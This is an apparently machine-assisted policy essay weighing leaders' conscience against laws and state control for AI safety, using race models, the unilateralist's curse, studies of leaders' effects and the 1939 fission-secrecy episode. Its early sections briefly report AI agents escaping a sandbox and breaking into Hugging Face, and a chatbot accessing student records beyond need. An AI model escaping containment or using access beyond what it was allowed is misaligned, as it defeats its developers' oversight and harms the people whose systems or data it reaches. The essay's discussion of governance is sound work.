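# Does AI safety depend on the conscience of a few leaders, or on institutions, regulation and the state?

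## Three answers to who will keep AI safe

On 30 November 2026 the heads of two leading AI companies called for limits on their own industry. In the essay *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed a law that would let the US government block the training or release of a dangerous AI model. Within hours, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and its president, Greg Brockman, urged AI companies in *People must remain in control of the future* to agree on how far machines' abilities may exceed people's. Some readers take the two statements as a sign that the right people are in charge, because these leaders see the danger and accept limits that would cost them money. Others conclude that people who keep building something they fear should not be in charge of it.

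The dispute is about who should decide how fast AI develops and what companies may release. One answer is to rely on the good sense of a few company heads. Another is to rely on laws that elected legislatures pass and regulators enforce, and a third is to put the work under the direct control of the state. None of these determines how cautious the decisions will be, because a company head may be more or less willing than a government to halt a project.

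### What a frontier developer does, and who can stop it

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind are frontier developers, companies that train the most capable general AI models of their time. These frontier models can write software, answer scientific questions and carry out long tasks on a computer. Each model consists of a very large set of numbers called weights. In pretraining, the first stage, thousands of specialised chips adjust the weights for weeks or months until the model predicts text well. Further training teaches the model to follow instructions, use tools and refuse some requests. The company tests the model, often uses it for its own projects, and then decides whether to release it, either as an online service or by publishing the weights for anyone to download.

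A model can therefore matter before the public has heard of it. On the day of the two statements, Anthropic disclosed that unreleased versions of its model Claude had found a new way to attack the mathematics behind recent encryption standards (VandeHei and Allen, 2026, *AI leaders beg*). The attack needs too much computing power to be practical, but it alarmed cryptographers enough that they formed an emergency review group.

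"Safety" here refers mainly to two dangers. People may misuse a model, for instance to break into computer systems or make a biological weapon, or developers may lose control of it, so that it acts against their wishes and they cannot reliably correct it. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026), the September essay that preceded the November one, names both and adds serious economic disruption. Loss of control already has small precedents. In the summer of 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing escaped their sandbox, a sealed-off computing environment, and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. August (2026) writes in *An Inside Look At How To Tame Unstoppable AI* that OpenAI's internal teams had seen warning signs for weeks before anyone outside found out. Recursive self-improvement, the use of AI to build the next, more capable generation of AI, adds to the worry because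 a new generation could arrive before anyone has understood the last. Amodei proposes pacing, which means deliberately limiting how fast AI capabilities improve so that safety work can keep up.

Today, a company's chief executive can in practice start or stop a training run, with a few senior colleagues and under a board of directors. OpenAI paused training and testing of its most capable models in September after an agent escaped a training sandbox. *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (Constantin, 2026) quotes the company as saying that the pause came "at a real competitive cost". Anthropic delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks. According to *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026), the company wanted time to secure the weights against theft and to improve alignment, the work of making a model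 behave as its developers intend. Amodei said that no security incident had prompted the delay.

American law does not require developers to get permission before training or releasing a model. Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company whose directors must weigh a stated public purpose alongside shareholders' interests. Its board can therefore legally choose caution, but it has no duty to stop. VandeHei and Allen relay reporting that many employees at OpenAI and Anthropic think their companies' most powerful internal models can no longer be safely released. Employees can object, but they do not make the decision. Demis Hassabis, who leads Google DeepMind, said in February 2025 that the people leading the technology carried a huge amount of responsibility, "probably too much" (Pillay, 2025, *The 'Oppenheimer Moment' That Looms Over Today's AI Leaders*).

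### Restraint by a few informed leaders

The best argument for relying on company heads is that they see test results before any outsider does, understand what the results mean, and can halt a training run the same afternoon. A legislature would need months to learn of the problem and longer to agree on a remedy, which might by then apply only to a model that is no longer in use.

Amodei adds a theory of how one company's restraint could spread, which he calls the "Race to the Top". When Anthropic adopts a responsible practice, engineers who care about it choose Anthropic over its rivals, and Amodei asks each of them to tell the companies they turned down why. The rivals, who want the same engineers, then take an interest in the practice. Customers and the press sometimes exert similar pressure. Amodei compares the effect to Adam Smith's invisible hand and reports that it works "almost without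 fail", but he is an interested party and gives no figures. His claim is also more plausible for a practice that is easy to copy than for one that would shorten a company's lead by months.

Amodei also concedes that the strategy works better for a company at the front, and that such a company speeds up everyone else. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz considers this a nearly decisive objection. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (2026), he argues that Anthropic's example draws rivals into a race towards superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond human ability, as well as a race for better safety. He also argues that the safety standard at the "top" is still badly inadequate.

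President Donald Trump trusts company heads for different reasons. On 29 September 2026 he signed a voluntary accord at the White House with Amodei, Brockman, Elon Musk and the heads of Google, Meta and Nvidia. The companies promised internal controls, an independent external auditor and a board committee to read the auditors' reports. Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard (2026), in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*, report that Trump called the accord "morally binding" and said of the executives that "they understand that they have to self-police". He expects growth from AI to outdo the industrial revolution, and he believes government restrictions would hold back the leader in a race with China where only first place counts. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summarised the president's terms as pressing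 ahead, projecting optimism and self-policing.

The accord is a voluntary commitment, a company's public promise that no authority can enforce. Trump seems content with that. Amodei is not content to rely on conscience alone. He wants a law as well as the Race to the Top, because only a law binds companies that would never volunteer.

### Laws made through elections and legislatures

That last point is the core of the second answer. A binding rule is a legal requirement, with someone empowered to check compliance and punish breaches. It applies to careful and careless developers alike, and remains in force when a company changes its chief executive.

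Tom Wheeler, a former chairman of the Federal Communications Commission who now writes for the Brookings Institution, a Washington research institute, has held this position through several rounds of the debate. In *Governing the AI Transition* (2026), he argues that without rules companies act "unilaterally in their own interest". After the White House accord, he objected in *Trump's 'morally binding' AI pact is not enough* (2026) that it left developers free to define the scope of their own oversight. *With AI we need both competition and safety*, an earlier Brookings essay, argues on economic grounds for one enforceable standard for all, because without one some firms cut corners for profit and the rest of society bears the harm from their unsafe products.

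Dave Karpf, who studies political communication, reaches a similar view by considering the leaders themselves. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) accepts that Amodei has a conscience and believes what he writes, but still would not let the industry design its own supervision. One of Karpf's examples is the embedded evaluator, an outside examiner who works inside an AI company with access like an employee's. Amodei cites bank supervisors as a precedent, but Karpf replies that they work inside banks because the government requires it and can impose heavy fines.

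A university hired August, a professional AI auditor, to examine a chatbot that answered students' questions about the academic calendar. She found that it had been opening students' personal records unnecessarily. The engineers had fixed the fault when they noticed it but kept no official record, because no rule required one. Outsiders learned of the failure only because the university had chosen to invite an auditor. One chatbot is weak evidence about frontier developers, but the Hugging Face break-in shows the same dependence on the builder's goodwill. To end that dependence, August would require registration of frontier models, incident reports by a legal deadline, and independent audits that cover testing as well as finished products.

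There is also an argument from legitimacy. If AI affects everyone, people who never chose Amodei or Altman should have some say in what the two men may risk on their behalf. In *Congress must pass a new federal law on AI governance*, Beier and MacCarthy (2026) call for rules that give a voice to civil society and to the people AI affects, and they think only Congress can restore public trust. The lawyer Zoë Baird (2026) argues in *A Congressional Commission on AI Risk is Overdue* that the industry's own alarm should end the debate over whether government should act, because industries seldom lobby for their own regulation.

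Supporters of legislation disagree about how far it should go. Disclosure rules require a company to publish its product's risks but let the company decide whether to release it. Licensing goes much further by prohibiting release until an authority approves the product. In the United States, there is also a dispute over preemption, in which federal law overrides state laws, because the states have so far done more than Congress. *AI Companies Can't Regulate Themselves. They Should Regulate Each Other* (Thomas, 2026) proposes that the industry write binding safety rules under government oversight, following a model from finance.

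The main weakness of the approach, which Wheeler himself acknowledges, is that lawmakers tend to define the future in terms of what they know today. That is a poor fit for a technology that changes every few months. A legislature can also fail to act. VandeHei and Allen found no new laws in the eleven weeks between Amodei's September essay and the November statements.

### Direct control by the state

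The best-known statement of the third answer is *Situational Awareness*, a long essay that Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, published in June 2024. It was more a forecast than a proposal. Aschenbrenner expected the US government to recognise the military importance of AI and to be running some form of national project by 2027 or 2028, much like the Manhattan Project that built the atomic bomb. The companies might survive as contractors, but the state would make the important decisions. The fullest version of this answer is nationalisation, in which the state takes ownership or full control of a company or activity.

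Aschenbrenner argued that if superintelligence would give its owner a decisive military advantage, foreign intelligence services would try to steal the weights, and a start-up could not keep them out. He also thought it reckless to leave such a weapon with a private chief executive when a government has a chain of command, courts and a long record of handling dangerous arms. As of December 2026, however, the leading companies are still in private hands, and Anthropic listed on the stock market in November.

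State control would take the decision away from people under pressure from investors to hurry, but would not necessarily give it to anyone more careful. A president who believes that coming second to China in the race would be a defeat might use full control of the companies to make them go faster.

### Those who want little of any of these

Some people think the danger is exaggerated, or that the proposed remedies would do more harm than the danger itself. David Sacks, co-chair of the president's science and technology council, dismissed Amodei's November plan as regulatory capture, the bending of rules or regulators to serve the industry they should restrain.

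*AI as Normal Technology* (2025), by the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, makes a more general argument by comparing AI to electricity. Inventions can come quickly, but hospitals, firms and courts take decades to reorganise around them, which gives society time to adapt. Narayanan and Kapoor would therefore focus on resilience, meaning better defences where harm would occur. They don't oppose all regulation, but they distrust restrictions on who may build powerful models because these concentrate power in a few hands. Their argument is strongest for harms that depend on widespread use. It is less reassuring about an agent that breaks out of a test environment, since that can happen before any customer has adopted the model.

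### Conscience and rationality

People who talk about "responsible leaders" conflate two qualities, conscience and rationality, and a leader can have either without the other. Conscience is the willingness to give something up for the sake of others. Rationality here means seeing one's own interest correctly, including the facts it depends on.

Suppose, for example, that releasing a model early would earn a company $2 billion but carry a 1 in 100 chance of an accident. The accident would cost the world $1,000 billion, of which $50 billion would fall on the company. The expected loss is therefore $10 billion for the world as a whole, including $0.5 billion for the company. A leader who counts only the company's money will release the model, without any error of reasoning, because $2 billion is more than $0.5 billion. A leader who cares about everyone's losses but believes the chance of an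 accident is 1 in 1,000 will release it too, because that belief puts the world's expected loss at only $1 billion. Only a leader who cares about the whole harm and judges the odds correctly will hold back.

The two failures need different remedies. If courts made the company pay for all the damage, the selfish leader would hold back too, but only if the company could pay, and a company worth less than the damage could not. (In a passage Mowshowitz quotes, Amodei wants to keep companies liable for harm but says liability alone is not enough.) The well-meaning leader needs something else, such as an outside examiner with the authority to correct a mistaken estimate.

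Critics of the industry allege both sorts of failure. Alex Pascal of Harvard's Berkman Klein Center told Rugaber and colleagues that race dynamics drive developers to unsafe decisions whose consequences fall on the American people. The physicist Max Tegmark, quoted by Pillay, fears that some leaders are "falling prey to wishful thinking" when they expect to control superintelligence, a mistake that sincere people can make too. Amodei thinks that the right choices can make the risks very small. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, answers that making them very small would take many years of slowdown and probably an international agreement. At least one of them is wrong, though both may be honest. Lifland would accept government power to block models, despite its problems, because he does not trust companies to weigh the risks of their own work accurately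 in the public interest.

James Madison defended the proposed US Constitution in *Federalist* No. 51, writing in 1788 that "If men were angels, no government would be necessary." He added that if angels governed, government would need no controls. Since neither is true, he argued, a constitution must enable the government to control the governed and then oblige it to control itself. His argument counts equally against trusting the heads of AI companies and against handing their power to officials whom nobody checks.

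In *The Open Society and Its Enemies* (1945), the philosopher Karl Popper proposed asking how people can organise their institutions so that bad or incompetent rulers cannot do too much damage. He preferred this to the question political theory had asked since Plato, "Who should rule?", which leads to the empty answer that the best and wisest should. For AI, this means asking what happens under each arrangement when the person in charge is vain, frightened or mistaken. Voters can remove a legislator, but it is less clear who could remove the head of a secret state project or a founder with a controlling share.

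Character still matters when we ask Popper's question. He compared institutions to fortresses, which need both a good design and a good garrison. His test also works best when there is time to notice a bad ruler and remove him. If one training run could do irreversible damage, removing a leader afterwards would be too late, and a great deal may depend on the people making the decisions. This is probably the best reason to keep asking about individuals.

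### Four questions for each case

The history of earlier technologies can help test these claims if the same four questions are asked about each episode. The first two are who saw the danger and who had the power to decide. These are often different people, as with the AI employees who doubt that their companies' models are safe to release. The third is what made others comply. A leader's restraint does little if rivals carry on, so it matters whether they followed because of a law, a treaty, a commercial interest or a good example. The fourth is whether the same thing would have happened without the person who decided. If someone else in that position would have done the same, the credit belongs to the circumstances. This question is the hardest to answer because it concerns events that did not happen.

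Five of the cases concern earlier technologies: the atomic bomb, germ weapons and gene splicing, the drug thalidomide, the chemicals that damaged the ozone layer, and nuclear power. Four concern AI up to December 2026 and cover AI companies' legal structures, their leaders' promises, legislation, and government control. The cases differ by design in who acted and how well it worked, so they help show how restraint comes about or breaks down. They are not a random sample, and counting them would not give the odds that conscience, law or the state will succeed next time. Historical records also cover disasters and dramatic rescues better than dangers that someone removed early and quietly.

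## Competition between AI companies and the influence of individual leaders

Researchers have studied in general terms what happens when a cautious company has less cautious rivals, and how much difference an individual leader makes. Some built small mathematical models of competition in which every decision-maker has the same character and only the situation differs. Others studied what happened to countries and companies when their leader suddenly died or fell ill.

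### A race between two teams

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models several teams competing to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a capability, which is its skill at building AI, and chooses a safety level between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (total safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is its capability minus its safety level, and the team with the highest score finishes first. The probability that the winner's AI works as intended equals the winner's safety level, so a level of 0.4 means a 40% chance of success and a 60% chance of disaster.

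The model also includes enmity, meaning how much a team minds a rival's win. A team values its own success at 1 and a disaster at 0, whoever causes it. It values a rival's success at 1 minus enmity. If enmity is 0, the team does not care who succeeds, and if enmity is 1, it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

Take two teams that know each other's capability, and call the difference between them the lead. Suppose the front-runner has chosen a safety level s. If the follower accepts defeat, the front-runner succeeds with probability s, so the follower's expected payoff is s × (1 − enmity). The follower can also overtake by taking fewer precautions. To make up for its lower capability it has to go below s − lead, but it has no reason to go further than that, so it would win with a safety level of almost exactly s − lead. Because it values its own success at 1, this is also its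 expected payoff. It will accept defeat as long as

s − lead ≤ s × (1 − enmity),

which simplifies to

s ≤ lead ÷ enmity.

The front-runner wants to be as safe as possible, since a disaster is worth nothing to it either. But if it goes above this limit, the follower undercuts it, the front-runner reduces its own precautions in response, and this continues until they are back at the limit. The front-runner's safety level is therefore its lead divided by enmity, capped at 1. Armstrong and colleagues give the same formula and the same reason, which is that at this point the follower's gain from winning does not make up for the extra risk.

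With a lead of 0.2, the formula gives these results:

| Enmity | Front-runner's safety | Chance of disaster | Follower's payoff if it accepts defeat | Follower's payoff if it overtakes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.2 | 80% | 0 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 0.4 | 60% | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| 0.2 | 1 | 0% | 0.8 | 0.8 |

The follower's two payoffs are equal in every row, as they should be at the break-even point. If the front-runner chose a safety level of 0.6 when enmity was 0.5, the follower would expect 0.3 from accepting defeat and 0.4 from overtaking, so it would overtake.

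No team in this model is reckless by temperament, and all of them dislike a disaster equally. The chance of a disaster still rises from zero to 80% as their enmity, or how much they mind each other's success, increases. A narrower lead also raises the risk. At an enmity of 0.5, reducing the lead from 0.2 to 0.1 halves the front-runner's safety level from 0.4 to 0.2.

More competitors usually mean narrower leads. If capabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1 and enmity is 1, the paper's formula gives an average chance of disaster of 67% for two teams and 83% for five. If capabilities are spread between 0 and 2 instead, the two-team figure falls to 42%, because skill then matters more and skimping on precautions helps a team less.

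Armstrong and colleagues were surprised to find that the 67% risk of disaster for two teams falls to 50% when no team knows anyone's capability, including its own. A team has more reason to cut precautions when it can see a rival just behind it. This slightly complicates the case for making AI companies disclose more, since a report on what a new model can do also tells competitors how far ahead its developer is. However, Armstrong's model doesn't cover disclosures that help outsiders spot a danger, which are what advocates of disclosure mainly want.

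### A legal minimum, and a rival it does not cover

Armstrong and colleagues left laws out of their model, but one is easy to add. If a binding rule sets a minimum safety level of 0.5 for both teams and the lead is again 0.2, the follower cannot overtake a front-runner whose safety level is 0.7, because it cannot go below 0.5. The front-runner can therefore use its whole lead for precautions. At enmity of 1, its safety level rises from 0.2 to 0.7, well above the legal minimum. In general, its safety level is the minimum plus the lead, or the lead divided by enmity if that is higher, up to a maximum of 1.

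Suppose the law covers only the front-runner, perhaps because the follower is in another country. The front-runner has to stay at 0.5 or above, and the follower wins with a safety level just under 0.3. At enmity of 0.5, the law makes the outcome less safe, because without it the front-runner would have won with a level of 0.4. At enmity of 1, the outcome is a little safer than without the law (0.3 instead of 0.2), but the team outside the law now wins. President Trump worries about this case, in which American companies are restrained while China races on.

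A stricter law does better here. If the front-runner alone must keep a safety level of at least 0.8, the follower can win with a level just below 0.6, and it has no reason to take more risk than that. But this holds only if there is a single rival outside the law. If there are two, only 0.05 apart in capability, they also race each other, and at enmity of 0.5 the winner's safety level can be at most 0.05 ÷ 0.5, or 0.1.

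The same calculation applies when a company head voluntarily adopts a safety minimum, since that also binds only one team. Against one rival, at enmity of 0.5, promising to keep safety at 0.5 makes the outcome more dangerous than making no promise, while promising 0.8 makes it safer. In both cases the company that made the promise loses the race. Few investors would accept that, and after losing, the company can influence what happens next only if people still listen to it.

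### When everyone means well

In the race model, danger comes from rivalry. *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016) describes a problem that would remain without rivalry. In its hypothetical case, several people care only about the common good, and each can take a step that affects everyone. If each acts on their own judgement, someone will take the step more often than is good for the group.

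Suppose that releasing a certain kind of AI model would do more harm than good, and that five developers are each able to release one. All five assess the risk honestly, but each has a 10% chance of wrongly concluding that release is safe. The chance that all five hold back is 0.9⁵, or 59%, which leaves a 41% chance that at least one goes ahead. With twenty developers, that chance rises to 88%. For it to be only 10%, each developer's chance of error would have to be about 2% in a group of five, or about 0.5% in a group of twenty.

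In effect, the most optimistic developer decides for everyone. *Response to the Unilateralist's Curse* (Armstrong, 2016) starts from a similar problem at auctions, where the winner is often the bidder who most overestimated the item's value.

These percentages apply if the developers make their mistakes independently. If all five relied on the same misleading test, they would be wrong together, and the risk would stay at 10%. Real developers share some of their methods and evidence, so the risk with five should be between 10% and 41%.

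Bostrom and colleagues propose a principle of conformity, which discourages people from acting alone in such situations. People could, for instance, pool their evidence before deciding, or accept a vote. In the example above, if a release needed three of the five developers to agree, the chance of a mistaken release would be less than 1%.

But groups can also be wrong to hold back. If any one of five authorities can veto a very beneficial model, and each has a 10% chance of wrongly doing so, the chance of losing the benefit is again 41%. *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good*, an essay on a web forum, argues that acting without wider consent is usually beneficial. An employee who reveals a danger that colleagues want to keep quiet is also acting alone. The curse is a better argument against acting alone when the harm would be irreversible, because nobody could correct the mistake.

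### What the models leave out

Neither model includes persuasion. The race model treats enmity as a fixed number, but people can change it, and Armstrong and colleagues suggest building trust, sharing technology and merging projects. With a lead of 0.2, two company heads who persuaded each other to lower their enmity from 1 to 0.5 would double the winner's safety level. A leader can also reduce the unilateralist's curse by publishing convincing evidence of a danger. If that halved each developer's chance of error from 10% to 5%, the chance that at least one of the five wrongly goes ahead would fall from 41% to 23%. Amodei's "Race to the Top" depends on this kind of influence, but neither model can show whether it works.

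The model also assumes that the race happens only once and that safety is always a disadvantage. In *AI Arms Race*, an online discussion of the paper, one participant suggested that developers have some incentive to be safe because an AI has to be reliable to be useful in the real world, and proposed adding a government regulator to the model. Companies that release a new system every few months can also watch how their rivals behave and respond in kind, so they can build or lose trust over time.

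Finally, each model treats a developer as one person with one judgement, but a chief executive has a board, investors and employees, any of whom may push the decision one way or the other. How much the leader changes the outcome is an empirical question, and the best evidence comes from countries and ordinary companies.

### What happens when a national leader dies

A leader's effect is hard to measure because countries often change leaders for reasons connected with how the country is doing. A president can lose an election because of a recession, and a researcher who sees growth recover afterwards might wrongly credit the successor. Jones and Olken (2005), in *Do Leaders Matter?*, avoided this problem with a natural experiment, an event that changes one thing more or less at random without any researcher arranging it. They used the deaths of leaders in office, because the timing of a heart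 attack or a plane crash has little to do with the economy.

Jones and Olken collected data on 1,108 leaders of 130 countries between 1945 and 2000, of whom 105 died in office. They left out the 28 who were assassinated, because an assassination may well be a response to conditions in the country. Of the remaining deaths, 57 had usable growth figures for the years before and after. For each of these, they compared average growth in income per person over the five years before the death with the five years after it, excluding the year of death.

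Average growth stayed the same after leaders died, as one would expect if good and bad leaders are equally likely to die. But individual changes in growth were unusually large in both directions, with a variance 31% higher than normal for those countries. In China, growth averaged 1.7% a year under Mao Zedong and 5.9% afterwards. From the extra variation, Jones and Olken estimated that a one standard deviation improvement in leadership, roughly the step from an average leader to one better than five out of six, adds about 1.5 percentage points to annual growth. Over ten years, this would make a country about 16% richer than it would otherwise have been.

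If leaders made no difference, changes this unusual would occur by chance about 2% of the time on one of the paper's two statistical tests and about 6% of the time on the other. As a check, Jones and Olken reran the tests as if each leader had died five or six years earlier, and the effect disappeared.

The result most relevant to AI came when Jones and Olken divided the leaders by type of government. The estimated effect rose to 2.1 percentage points for the 29 autocrats, but they detected no effect for the 22 leaders of democracies. Among the autocrats, the effect was strong for nine who ruled without political parties, and they found none for fifteen who ruled with parties. Autocrats without a legislature also mattered more than those with one. Jones and Olken think this fits the sociologist Max Weber's view that individuals can be powerful, but only where a bureaucracy or strong social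 customs do not stand in their way.

The groups are small, and finding a clear effect among 29 leaders but not among 22 others does not prove that the groups differ. When Jones and Olken used other definitions of democracy, one of their tests did find some effect of democratic leaders. They were also measuring economic growth, which is very different from a decision to release a dangerous technology. Wars are perhaps more comparable, and they found no unusual change in those after a leader's death, but wars are so rare that they might easily have missed one.

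Knowing that leaders matter does not help much in choosing one. Easterly and Pennings (2020), in *Leader Value Added*, tried to estimate how much individual leaders contributed to economic growth and found that few had an effect distinguishable from chance. They concluded that it is difficult to know who is good for growth. That should worry anyone who would rely on picking the right person to run an AI company, because catastrophes prevented by good judgement leave no record comparable to yearly growth figures.

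### What happens when a chief executive is in hospital

For companies, Bennedsen, Pérez-González and Wolfenzon (2020), in *Do CEOs Matter?*, used illness instead of death. They matched chief executives' hospital records with the accounts of 12,753 Danish firms from 1996 to 2012. The advantage of using illness is that the chief executive usually returns, so they could compare the same firm with and without that person.

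A chief executive's ten-day hospital stay reduced a firm's operating profitability by 0.5 percentage points from an average of about 8.6%, a fall of nearly 6%. Investment also fell, and financial distress became more likely. Hospital stays by other senior managers had about half the effect. People who go into hospital usually miss much more work than the days they spend there. Danish employees who spent four to six days in hospital were absent for 39 days that year, compared with seven for those who were not hospitalised.

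To check whether poor company performance was making chief executives ill, rather than the reverse, Bennedsen and colleagues repeated their analysis with only those illnesses that doctors do not link to stress. They repeated it again with only the deadliest diseases, for which nobody would delay treatment until business was quiet. The results were similar both times. Firms whose chief executives later went into hospital had also not been doing badly beforehand.

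Bennedsen and colleagues found that chief executives mattered more in fast-growing firms and in industries with highly educated staff, and the frontier AI developers fit both descriptions. Chief executives also had large effects in family firms and in firms with no board. As in the autocracies Jones and Olken studied, individuals mattered most where nobody shared or checked their power. By this reasoning, a founder who controls the votes at an AI company would matter more than a hired manager whom a board can dismiss.

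There are good reasons not to apply the Danish percentages directly to AI companies. The business school INSEAD (2020) describes the firms as small and medium-sized, and a company with thousands of employees may cope better with an absence. The study also measures what a firm loses when its chief executive is away, not what would change if someone with other values had the job. *Good and Bad CEOs* (Jenter, Matveyev and Roth, 2024) comes closer to measuring that by examining how the stock market reacts when a chief executive dies. It concludes that chief executives are important, but that many of them reduce the value of their company, and that shareholders can tell which ones do. But shareholders are judging profits, so share prices would not show which chief executive was taking too great a risk with other people's lives.

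The studies of countries and companies suggest that institutions affect how much an individual leader matters. The weaker the boards, regulators and courts around AI companies are, the more depends on the character of the people who run them. Strong institutions can restrain good leaders as well as bad ones. Jones and Olken point out that democratic checks might have prevented Robert Mugabe's disastrous economic policies in Zimbabwe, but might also have held back Lee Kuan Yew's successful ones in Singapore. Similarly, a board that can overrule a reckless chief executive can also overrule one who wants to stop a profitable training run. Even in a democracy, a secret state project with a short chain of command could depend as much on one person as a private company does.

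### Whose preferences become law

How well institutions can restrain the leaders of AI companies depends partly on who influences those institutions. In *Testing Theories of American Politics* (2014), Gilens and Page found little evidence that elected government acts on what the public wants, although people who favour legislation usually assume that it will.

They used 1,779 survey questions from 1981 to 2002 that asked Americans whether they favoured a particular change in national policy. For each question, Gilens had estimated support among people in the middle of the income distribution and at the 90th percentile, whose households earned about $146,000 a year in 2012 dollars. He had also recorded which powerful interest groups took a side and whether the government adopted the change within four years.

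On their own, the preferences of average citizens predicted policy quite well, with a coefficient of 0.64 (a larger number means a stronger connection). When Gilens and Page held the influence of affluent people and interest groups constant, the coefficient for average citizens fell to 0.03, which is indistinguishable from zero. In the same calculation, the coefficient was 0.76 for the affluent and 0.56 for interest groups. The government adopted a change about 18% of the time if one in five affluent people supported it, and about 45% of the time if four in five did.

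According to Gilens and Page, ordinary people often get their way, but only by coincidence, because middle-income and affluent people often want the same thing. They also called their test tentative. All three influences together explained only about 7% of the variation in what the government did.

Other political scientists have challenged the result. Bashir (2015) argued that the calculation tends to underestimate the influence of average citizens, who got their way about as often as the affluent when the two disagreed. Peter Enns, in *Relative Policy Support and Coincidental Representation* (2015), argued that policy ends up roughly where it would if politicians listened to the middle class and ignored the affluent. He reasoned that the proposals most popular with one group are generally the most popular with the other, even when the groups differ in how strongly they support them.

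The most thorough criticism comes from Enns (2026). *How a Seemingly Innocuous and Intuitive Methodological Choice Confused a Generation* examines a method from Gilens's earlier work, which considered only the questions on which rich and poor differed by more than ten percentage points. Enns created 1,000 artificial datasets in which the two groups had exactly equal influence, but the method indicated that the rich had strong influence and the poor had none.

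The cause is Simpson's paradox, in which a pattern that holds within each of two groups disappears in the combined data. Greater support from the poor made adoption more likely, both among proposals that the rich liked more than the poor did and among proposals that the poor liked more. But the proposals that the poor liked more had a lower chance of adoption to begin with, and they also had the most support from the poor. When Gilens combined the two groups, that lower initial chance cancelled out the effect of the support.

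The 2014 article used a different calculation, and Enns objects that its result depends on an assumption about how much error the surveys of different income groups have in common. The preferences of the middle and the affluent have a correlation of 0.94, where 1 would mean that they rise and fall in perfect step. This is too close for the data to show whom politicians are following, and Enns does not conclude that everyone has equal influence. When Enns treated the public as a whole, policy responded to both public opinion and organised interests. The coefficient was 3.11 for the public and 2.37 for business groups, a difference that could be due to chance.

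The statistician Andrew Gelman (2026), in *Is government policy actually “virtually unrelated to the desires…”?*, accepts the technical point but doubts that it changes the political picture much. The very rich could still have far more influence than anyone else, and Enns agrees that they probably do. The surveys provide almost no information about them. Enns points out that a household at the 90th percentile might consist of two public school teachers in Bakersfield, California, whose preferences are a poor guide to how much influence a technology billionaire has.

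So the evidence does not support the strongest claim, that average Americans have almost no influence. Both Enns's figures and those of Gilens and Page show that organised business has influence. On this evidence, an AI law that the public wants and the industry opposes is possible, but the industry's opposition would make it less likely.

Any new law is also hard to pass, whoever supports or opposes it. In Gilens and Page's data, changes that 80% of the public supported became policy only about 43% of the time. Of the 1,357 proposals on which at least one interest group took a position, most of the groups involved opposed the change in 55% of cases and supported it in 36%. This bias toward the status quo helps those who oppose licensing frontier models.

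## Scientists, presidents and the atomic bomb, 1939 to 1963

Physicists recognised the danger of an atomic bomb before any government did, and in early 1939 a few of them still controlled the knowledge needed to build one. The Hungarian refugee Leo Szilard had been thinking since 1933 about a nuclear chain reaction, in which an atom breaks up and releases particles called neutrons, which break up more atoms. At the end of 1938, chemists in Berlin made this realistic by discovering that a uranium atom splits when a neutron hits it. If each split, or fission, released enough new neutrons, the reaction could multiply within a fraction of a second and a lump of uranium might explode.

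### Szilard's plan for secrecy

Szilard was in the United States when he heard the news, and he asked colleagues at Columbia University to keep further results from Germany. Enrico Fermi, the leading nuclear physicist there, answered "Nuts!" As Szilard remembered it, Fermi put the chance of a chain reaction at about 10%, and their colleague Isidor Rabi objected that 10% is not remote if people may die of it. *Scientists with a secret* (Weart, 1976) quotes Szilard's later view that both men had wanted to be conservative, which Fermi took to mean playing down an unlikely possibility and Szilard took to mean preparing for it.

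By mid-March, the Columbia physicists and a team under Frédéric Joliot in Paris had each found that fission releases neutrons. Joliot's team published at once. A chain reaction depended on how many neutrons each fission released, and nobody had yet published that number, so Szilard thought there was still a secret worth keeping. Fermi disagreed but let Columbia's papers wait while a senior colleague considered the matter.

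Szilard and his friends proposed that laboratories keep sending papers to journals, but that the journals delay printing them. The journals would record the date of each paper to protect its author's claim to a discovery, and researchers in America, Britain, France and Denmark would meanwhile exchange manuscripts privately. Two prominent British physicists promised support, a rival group in Washington agreed, and the Danish physicist Niels Bohr went along despite his doubts.

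Joliot refused because he believed in open science, and his team found it hard to believe that every laboratory would keep to a pact which, as far as they knew, came from two refugees on the fringe of the Columbia group. If a rival published first, they might also lose the money they needed to develop nuclear power, which they expected long before any bomb. An American press release had wrongly suggested that scientists in Washington had already announced the French discovery. On 22 April Joliot's team published an estimate of three to four neutrons per fission. Physicists in Britain and Germany then alerted their governments, and both countries began official research.

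This was close to the unilateralist's curse, since several laboratories were willing to wait and one was enough to end the secrecy. But besides being the most optimistic about the danger, Joliot doubted that the others would keep quiet. A promise from Fermi or Bohr might have reassured him.

A similar scheme worked a year later. In June 1940, as German troops overran France, the physicist Gregory Breit asked the editors of American journals to send him papers on fission before printing them. His committee held back the sensitive ones and promised their authors credit later. No law required anyone to cooperate, but the war had changed people's minds, and nearly all important American physics papers passed through the same few editors. Weart thinks this secrecy may have affected the war. Fermi had found that carbon could slow neutrons in a reactor without absorbing many of them, and he kept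 the result to himself at a colleague's request. German scientists wrongly concluded that carbon would not work and turned to a rare form of hydrogen, but they never obtained enough of it.

### The Manhattan Project

Fear of Germany made Szilard want an American bomb as well as secrecy. He drafted the letter that Albert Einstein signed on 2 August 1939, warning President Franklin Roosevelt that "extremely powerful bombs" were conceivable. The economist Alexander Sachs took it to the White House in October. According to *The Manhattan Project* (Gosling, 2010), Roosevelt set up a committee because he could not risk Hitler alone having such a weapon. The committee promised $6,000 for materials, and for months nobody in the United States ran an experiment aimed at a chain reaction in natural uranium. The scientists had gained the president's interest, but little happened until he committed the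 army and almost unlimited money.

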